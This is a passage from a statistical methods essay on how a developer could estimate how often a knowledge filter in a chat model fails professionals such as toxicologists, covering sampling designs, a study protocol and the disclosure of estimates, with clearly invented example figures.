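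A calculation with invented figures shows the method, known as difference-in-differences. Suppose that the developer of the filtered model gives toxicologists access to the removed knowledge on a certain day. Three months later, conversations that need this knowledge have risen from 60 to 90 per million. Over the same period, pharmacists' questions about drug interactions, which the filter never affected, have risen by 10%. If toxicologists' questions would otherwise have grown at the same rate, they would have reached 66, and the estimate of hidden demand is

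$$90 - 60 \times 1.1 = 24 \text{ per million}$$

The original count would then have missed more than a quarter of the conversations that toxicologists wanted to have. With a sample of a million conversations from each period, before and after the change, the 95% interval would run from about −1 to 49 per million. Ten million from each period would narrow it to between 16 and 32 per million. Both intervals reflect only sampling error, not errors in the labels or in the pharmacists' growth rate.

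Some of the 24 might be toxicologists who moved from another company's model, which makes them new demand for this developer but not for chat models in general. Others might be trying out the new access and lose interest within a month, so the developer should keep counting for longer than that. The developer could test the growth assumption by checking whether toxicologists' and pharmacists' questions had risen together before the change.

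Relaxing a classifier is a cleaner test than relaxing a filter, because a developer can change a classifier overnight without changing the model, but it normally changes a filter only when it trains a new model. In the calculation above, the developer could avoid this problem by giving the old model a database of the missing knowledge, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest.

The data for such a study are becoming easier to collect. Anthropic (2026) now samples conversations every day for its Economic Index. METR's pilot sample spanned the release of a new Claude model so that METR could compare usage before and after. Following the same people over time would be harder, because Anthropic's privacy rules are based on the assumption that each study has its own random sample. The company says it would revisit the rules if it ever supported longitudinal research.

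Low use doesn't always indicate hidden demand. Boston Children's Hospital gave its staff a chatbot approved for patient data. In *Utilization of a HIPAA-compliant large language model chatbot*, Rader, Rai and colleagues (2026) asked people who had signed up but hardly used it why. Of the 142 who replied, 51.4% said they had not had time to explore it, and only 4.2% said it had not solved their problem or that its output was not useful. The response rate was about 10%, but the answers suggest that some toxicologists may stay away for reasons other than a filter.

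A restriction can suppress demand before it takes effect. The same hospital, for example, capped how much text each person could process in a month. About 59 people reached the cap, and the logs record when. Several others wrote that they were "stressed" or "worried" about running out. Presumably some of them asked less as a result, but we can't tell from the logs how much less.

### Public and donated conversations

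Researchers who cannot get a developer's records can use conversations collected elsewhere. WildChat is the largest of the commonly used collections, but few of its users stay long. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) found that nearly 95% of WildChat's 2.6 million users had a single conversation, and only 837 had at least 100 conversations over 90 days or more. Users also know in advance that their conversations will be public. A security analyst would be foolish to paste in a client's log file under those terms, so WildChat probably misses the most useful cases.

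Karnam and colleagues instead asked 300 people to request their ChatGPT histories under European data protection law and donate them. This produced 138,231 conversations, averaging six exchanges each, compared with 2.6 among WildChat's heaviest users. Most of these conversations took place before the donors knew about the study, so it is less likely to have changed what they asked. Researchers can also read the text, so experts could label it and replay the questions through a filtered model.

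The main weakness of donated conversations is who donates them. Karnam and colleagues recruited donors through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recruited 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan through a website for paid online tasks. They note that a smaller share of these donors hold salaried office jobs than in the general population. At the invented rate, their 202,590 conversations would include about 41 from toxicologists. The real number could well be zero, or several hundred if a single toxicologist took part.

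Commercial panels offer similar data. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) used ChatGPT and Gemini histories that people had sold for research through a company called Measure Protocol. If participants shared both histories, an analyst could see whether someone who was refused by one model asked the other the same question a few minutes later, which no single developer's records can show.

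Toxicologists recruited directly, for example through professional societies, could donate conversations from their personal accounts. But they might need permission to share conversations from work, which may contain patients' details or a client's secrets.

### Logs held by employers

An employer can know each user's job and may keep conversations that the developer deletes. At Boston Children's, the company that supplies the model keeps no queries, but the hospital stores every conversation in its own encrypted database. Rader and colleagues had a model sort staff into clinical, scientific and operational roles by job title and department. Of the 1,259 people with known roles, 22.6% were scientists.

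In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) used such logs to study one of the professions that matter here. They analysed the questions that 45 analysts at eSentire, a security firm, asked GPT-4 during ten months of live investigations. The analysts mostly wanted help interpreting commands and other technical data, or improving their writing. A filter aimed at attack techniques would hardly affect the writing requests, but it might affect the technical ones, since an analyst who finds a suspicious command wants to know what an intruder could do with it.

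The study also shows how cleaning the data can easily remove evidence of gaps. The researchers excluded 32 of the 3,122 questions because the model could not give a meaningful response, for example when the input was missing. That is sensible in a study of how analysts use a model, but a study of gaps would have to start with those 32. They are only 1% of the questions, and confident wrong answers would remain among the other 3,090, because the researchers did not set out to study the quality of the answers. A follow-up described in CSIRO's *AI cybersecurity study* will compare two years of logs with the analysts' accounts of their experience, which may reveal some failures that the logs do not.

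Employers' rules also affect what appears in the logs. eSentire barred its analysts from submitting confidential data, and only volunteers took part. *Uses of generative AI by non-clinician staff at an academic medical center* covers 30,503 conversations from people in 239 roles at Stanford Medicine Children's Hospital, but most of the hospital's physicians work for the university, which encourages them to use a different chatbot. A researcher who looked for toxicologists in the hospital's logs would miss many who work there.

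These logs are still an efficient way to measure what a known group needs. The 45 security analysts had 532 conversations, or about 12 each. If toxicologists used a model at the same rate, 17 of them would produce 200 conversations in ten months, as many as the hypothetical random sample of a million contains. Their employers could arrange for colleagues to read the conversations and grade the answers, which a developer can rarely do. But if all 17 worked in one poisons unit, the results might mostly reflect its region's snakes and household chemicals.

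## A worked estimate from start to finish

Having experts read every conversation that a classifier flags, plus a sample of the rest, is two-phase sampling. *The Cost-Effectiveness of Reclassification Sampling for Prevalence Estimation* (Bekmetjev, VanBruggen and colleagues, 2012) describes the usual form, in which researchers run an imperfect test on everyone in a sample and a "gold standard" test on some of them, then use the results from people who took both to correct the total.

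According to *Two-Phase Sampling for Simultaneous Prevalence Estimation and Case Detection* (2004), efficiency alone may not justify the extra phase, but it can be worthwhile if the researchers also need to find cases for a second study. A developer counting toxicologists also needs to find their conversations in order to replay them. At the invented rate, 10,000 random conversations would include only two from toxicologists.

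### Two-phase sampling for a rare group

Suppose that a screen divides the sample into flagged and unflagged conversations, and experts read some of each. The standard estimate of prevalence and its standard error are

$$\hat{\pi} = \sum_h W_h\,\hat{p}_h, \qquad SE^2 = \sum_h W_h^2\,\frac{\hat{p}_h(1-\hat{p}_h)}{n_h}$$

Here $W_h$ is the share of the sample in group $h$, $n_h$ is the number of conversations the experts read from that group, and $\hat{p}_h$ is the share of those that are true cases. A group that the experts read in full adds no error. In the invented sample of a million conversations, they can read all 1,180 flagged conversations, so the error comes from the other 998,820.

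*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) recommends reading a small pilot sample from each group, then assigning more labels to large groups and groups where the answers vary. It also adds one imaginary case and one imaginary non-case to each group, so that a group with no cases in its pilot sample still gets some labels. Given the true shares in our invented example, the best allocation would assign about nine in ten labels to unflagged conversations.

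Even so, experts who read 10,000 unflagged conversations would probably find no toxicologists, and the formula would give an error of zero for that group. But with none found in 10,000, the screen could still have missed up to about 300 conversations, at 95% confidence. It caught 180, so the true total could be more than twice that.

*Prediction-powered estimators for finite population statistics in highly imbalanced textual data* (Waldetoft, Torgander and Magnusson, 2025) contains an example of this problem, in an estimate of how many of Sweden's roughly 1.5 million police reports from 2022 described hate crimes. One author read 100 reports that the classifier had flagged and 100 that it had not, which gave an estimate of 4,618 with a standard error of 263. That standard error was misleadingly small. The unflagged sample contained no hate crimes, so the formula treated more than a million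 unflagged reports as certainly free of them. A second sample of 200 reports, drawn with probability proportional to the classifier's scores, gave an estimate of 6,051 with a standard error of 548.

Score-weighted sampling works because the analyst knows each conversation's chance of selection and can correct for it:

$$\hat{T} = \sum_i \frac{y_i}{q_i}$$

$\hat{T}$ is the estimated number of cases, $q_i$ is the chance that the experts read conversation $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if conversation $i$ is a true case and 0 otherwise. A true case with a 1 in 100 chance of being read counts as 100 cases. Waldetoft and colleagues calculate that a plain random sample would have needed about 28,000 reports to match the precision they got from 200.

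Pinterest uses score-weighted sampling every day to estimate how often users see content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reports that violations were 6 to 11 times as common in these samples as in samples weighted by views alone. With a tenfold increase, a sample of 10,000 unflagged conversations would contain an average of two missed conversations from toxicologists instead of 0.2, and the chance of finding none would fall from 82% to about 14%.

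An inaccurate score makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. However, a true case with a very low score counts as a huge number of cases if it is drawn. In simulations by Waldetoft and colleagues, such cases occasionally produced estimates that were far too high. The analyst can limit this error by giving every conversation a minimum chance of selection. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) proves that the estimate is also unbiased if the analyst first divides the data into groups and then weights by score within each.

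### The protocol

These steps divide the work between a developer, which holds the conversations, and an outside partner such as a university. They assume the deployed chat model is filtered, as in the toxicologist example.

1. Before anyone looks at the data, the developer and the partner write down which topics the filter removes, who counts as a toxicologist, what counts as a failure, which weeks and plans the study covers, and which privacy rule applies. The partner publishes a dated copy, or leaves it with a third party if the list of topics is sensitive.
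2. The partner drafts fixed questions, each with a "cannot tell" option, and tries them on public conversations. The developer then tests them on a few thousand of its own, since public collections can be misleading.
3. The developer draws a large sample in which every conversation has the same chance of selection.
4. An unfiltered model screens each conversation and scores from 0 to 100 how likely it is to come from a toxicologist at work. The developer has to ask for a number, because language models don't provide one by default.
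5. The developer invites the users behind all the flagged conversations, and behind a score-weighted sample of the unflagged ones, to share the conversation and state their profession. Software sends the invitations, so no member of staff sees who received one.
6. Two toxicologists separately judge whether each shared conversation from a colleague in their field needed the removed knowledge. A third settles disagreements.
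7. The developer replays the conversations that needed it through matched filtered and unfiltered models, and the partner's experts grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them.
8. The partner recruits other toxicologists through professional societies and asks them to donate conversations. The share that the screen flags is an estimate of its sensitivity.
9. The partner weights the results by their chances of selection and corrects for the toxicologists the screen missed.
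10. The developer applies the privacy rule to the counts. The partner widens the range to allow for any added noise and publishes it.

Asking users for their profession in step 5 removes the need to guess it from the text. It also saves the experts from reading the many flagged conversations from students and worried parents. But people who accept the invitation may differ from those who don't. For instance, a toxicologist who got a bad answer may be keener to take part. The developer can check for this by comparing the two groups' scores and automatic labels, although these won't reveal every difference.

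### How large a sample

Suppose the invented sample of a million conversations contains 30 gaps and every label is correct. A different million would probably contain a few more or fewer. US health statisticians face the same problem when they count deaths from rare causes. In *Implementation of New Data Presentation Standards for Rates and Counts for Mortality*, Kochanek, Murphy and colleagues model such counts with a Poisson distribution, so the relative standard error of a count $D$ is $1/\sqrt{D}$, or 18% for 30 gaps.

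For counts below 100, they calculate the 95% interval from the gamma distribution:

$$\left[\,\Gamma^{-1}_{D}(0.025),\ \ \Gamma^{-1}_{D+1}(0.975)\,\right]$$

$\Gamma^{-1}_{a}$ is the inverse of a gamma distribution with shape $a$ and scale 1, a standard spreadsheet function. CDC's *Lower and upper 95 percent confidence limit factors* lists precomputed factors to multiply by the count. For a count of 30, the factors are 0.675 and 1.428, which give a range of about 20 to 43.

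If the service handled a billion conversations a week (an assumed figure), the estimate would be 30,000 gaps a week, with a range of about 20,000 to 43,000 before accounting for labelling error. The larger total doesn't make the estimate more precise, because it still depends on 30 observed failures.

Kochanek and colleagues withhold a death rate if it is based on fewer than 10 deaths or if its 95% interval is wider than 160% of the rate. A count of 30 passes both tests. At the invented rate, a sample as small as those in Anthropic's pilot would contain only seven or eight gaps, so it would fail the first test.

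To get a 95% margin of error of $\pm m$, the analyst needs about $(1.96/m)^2$ gaps. The next table converts that number into conversations at the invented rate, and into dollars at the $48.81 per 100,000 conversations that Tamkin and colleagues estimated for a full pass with Clio in 2024.

| Margin of error | Gaps needed | Conversations | Cost of one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 43 | 1.4 million | $700 |
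| 20% | 96 | 3.2 million | $1,560 |
| 10% | 384 | 12.8 million | $6,250 |
| 5% | 1,537 | 51.2 million | $25,000 |

Reaching a margin of 10% therefore costs about $6,250, or around $4,200 if the model only answers a yes-or-no screening question. The sample would be about 1.3% of one week's conversations on the assumed service. Even at ten times the price, running the model on it would be a small expense for a company that trains chat models.

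The table assumes that each gap comes from a different person. If each affected toxicologist had gaps in four conversations, the standard error would double. The developer can allow for this by resampling whole accounts instead of single conversations when it calculates the interval.

### The estimate with incomplete consent

A developer that ran the protocol on 12.8 million conversations would miss some of the 384 gaps because some users would decline to share their conversations. Suppose one in five agrees to share. The screen still has 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity.

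| Stage (all figures invented) | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Sampled | 12,800,000 |
| Flagged by the screen | 15,100 |
| Flagged and shared by the user | 3,020 |
| From toxicologists | 461 |
| Needing the removed knowledge | 138 |
| Only the unfiltered model answers well | 74 |
| Only the filtered model answers well | 5 |

Subtracting the 5 from the 74 leaves 69 gaps. The partner divides by 0.2 to allow for users who declined and by 0.9 to allow for toxicologists the screen missed:

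$$\frac{69}{0.2 \times 0.9} \approx 383$$

This is 30 per million, the correct answer, with a 95% range of about 22 to 38 per million. The range would be 27 to 33 if every user had agreed and every label were right. On the assumed service, 22 to 38 per million is 22,000 to 38,000 gaps a week.

The correction for missed toxicologists is the least certain part of the calculation. Suppose the developer also invites the users behind 50,000 unflagged conversations, chosen by score, and 10,000 accept. If weighting by score makes toxicologists ten times as common in the sample, about two of those who accept would be toxicologists, each representing about 128 missed conversations. That suggests the screen missed 10% of toxicologists' conversations, but by CDC's factors for a count of two, the true share could be from 1% to 29%. Conversations donated by toxicologists would give a better estimate.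 If the screen flagged 180 of 200, the range would be 7% to 15%, as long as the donors' questions resemble those of other toxicologists.

The unflagged sample is still useful because it could expose a serious failure. If the screen had missed half of the toxicologists' conversations, the sample of 10,000 would contain about 18 of them instead of two, and the developer would know that the donors were unrepresentative.

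Expert time is manageable. If two toxicologists each spend two minutes on each of the 461 conversations, they would need about 31 hours in total, and grading the replayed answers would take another 92. Permission is harder to get than computing or expert time. The developer would have to send about 65,000 invitations, and it might be reluctant to tell so many people that it wants to study something they typed. Only about 10% of people replied to the hospital survey by Rader and colleagues. If the response rate were 10% instead of 20%, the range would widen to about 19 to 41 per million.

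The privacy rule matters less at this size. Noise with an $\varepsilon$ of 1 would barely change the counts of 74 and 5. A minimum count of 50 would hide the 5, but the developer could still release the difference of 69 and its standard error.

### How the answer moves with the assumptions

The ranges so far allow for random variation but not for wrong assumptions. The next table shows how the estimate would change if each assumption were changed one at a time.

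| What changes (all figures invented) | Assumption | Gaps per million |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Screen misses 10%; replay identifies the cause | 30 |
| Specificity, if the analyst corrects the raw flags by formula | 99.89% | 13 |
| | 99.91% | 47 |
| Share of toxicologists' conversations the screen misses | 0% | 27 |
| | 30% | 39 |
| | 50% | 54 |
| Cause of the failures | Every failure is a gap | 50 |
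| | Web search fixes 18 of the 30 | 12 |

The specificity rows apply to a developer that skips the invitations and uses the Rogan-Gladen correction instead. Asking users their profession avoids that correction's extreme sensitivity to small errors, which is the best reason to take the trouble to get consent.

Errors can also combine. If the screen missed half of the toxicologists' conversations and the analyst counted every failure as a gap, the corrected estimate would be 90 per million, three times the base figure. A larger sample would narrow the interval without fixing either error. Dobi and colleagues found something similar at Pinterest, where day-to-day changes in many categories came less from sampling error than from ambiguous labels and shifts in the mix of content. In those cases, they improve the labelling instructions and have people check more of the labels.

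Web search raises a different issue, because the correct answer is 30 for the model alone and 12 with search on. A developer should publish both numbers.

If the developer only wants to know whether a filter does much damage, the top of the range may be the most useful number. *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks* (Torabi, Arora and colleagues, 2020) describes how Facebook reported an upper limit when it estimated that only 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 items broke a rule. On some days, reviewers found no violations in their sample, and a simple estimate of zero would have been plainly wrong. The invented gap rate, 3 in 100,000, is within Facebook's range. The developer could say that gaps probably affect no more than 38 conversations per million, if the screen's sensitivity and the judgements of cause are right.

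### Signs of a bad estimate

Updating the model that scores conversations for sampling should not change the estimate much. When Pinterest updates its scoring model, Dobi and colleagues calculate the estimate with both the old and the new scores. The two estimates should agree within their margins of error, although one may be more precise. If the estimated number of toxicologists doubled after such an update, the sampling weights would probably be wrong. A jump on the day the developer changed the model that labels conversations would also be suspicious, and the developer should relabel some older conversations with the new model before reporting a trend.

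Agreement between two runs of the same classifier is weak evidence that it is accurate. Bekmetjev and colleagues studied a method that estimates error rates from disagreements between runs, which assumes that a mistake the first time doesn't make a mistake the second time more likely. Even when that assumption held, the method did badly for rare conditions. In the worst case they simulated, with a test that was 80% accurate, it estimated a prevalence of 3.0% when the true figure was 0.1%. A language model's mistakes are also unlikely to be independent. If it mistakes a pharmacology student's question for a toxicologist's on the first run, it will probably do the same on the second.

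An estimate may also depend on only a few conversations. Analysts can check this with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted conversations that would give about the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Here $w_i$ is the number of conversations that conversation $i$ represents. If 100 conversations each had a weight of 1 and another had a weight of 100, the effective sample size would be about 4. An analyst who saw this should have experts recheck the heavily weighted conversation before publishing anything.

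Some signs of error are visible without calculation. A negative count means that the assumed specificity is too low or that random variation is larger than the signal. An estimate that implies more toxicologists than exist means that the screen has counted other people. If the report gives an error of zero for the unflagged conversations, the analyst has treated finding no missed cases as proof that none exist.

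### What a published estimate should disclose

Readers should be able to redo the calculation with their own assumptions. At a minimum, they need:

- the definitions of the profession, the removed knowledge and a failure, and the date on which the developer and partner fixed them;
- the product, plans and dates the sample covers, how many conversations it contains, and which customers it leaves out;
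- the name and version of each model that screened, labelled or answered conversations, with its instructions;
- how many conversations the screen flagged, how many flagged and unflagged conversations people checked, and how many true cases they found in each group;
- the estimated sensitivity, with its range and the source of the test conversations, and the specificity if the calculation uses it;
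- how many users the developer invited, how many agreed, and how the two groups differed;
- the replay results with and without web search, including cases in which both models failed, and how often the graders disagreed;
- the minimum group size or the amount of noise, whether the guarantee protects a conversation or a person, and the share of conversations in any category the developer withheld;
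- the estimate before and after correction, with a statement of which errors the range includes.

Some of these counts will be small enough to need protection too. The developer can add noise to them or combine categories, but it should say which counts it changed. If it cannot publish the list of removed topics, it could let the partner confirm that the experts used the list fixed at the start.
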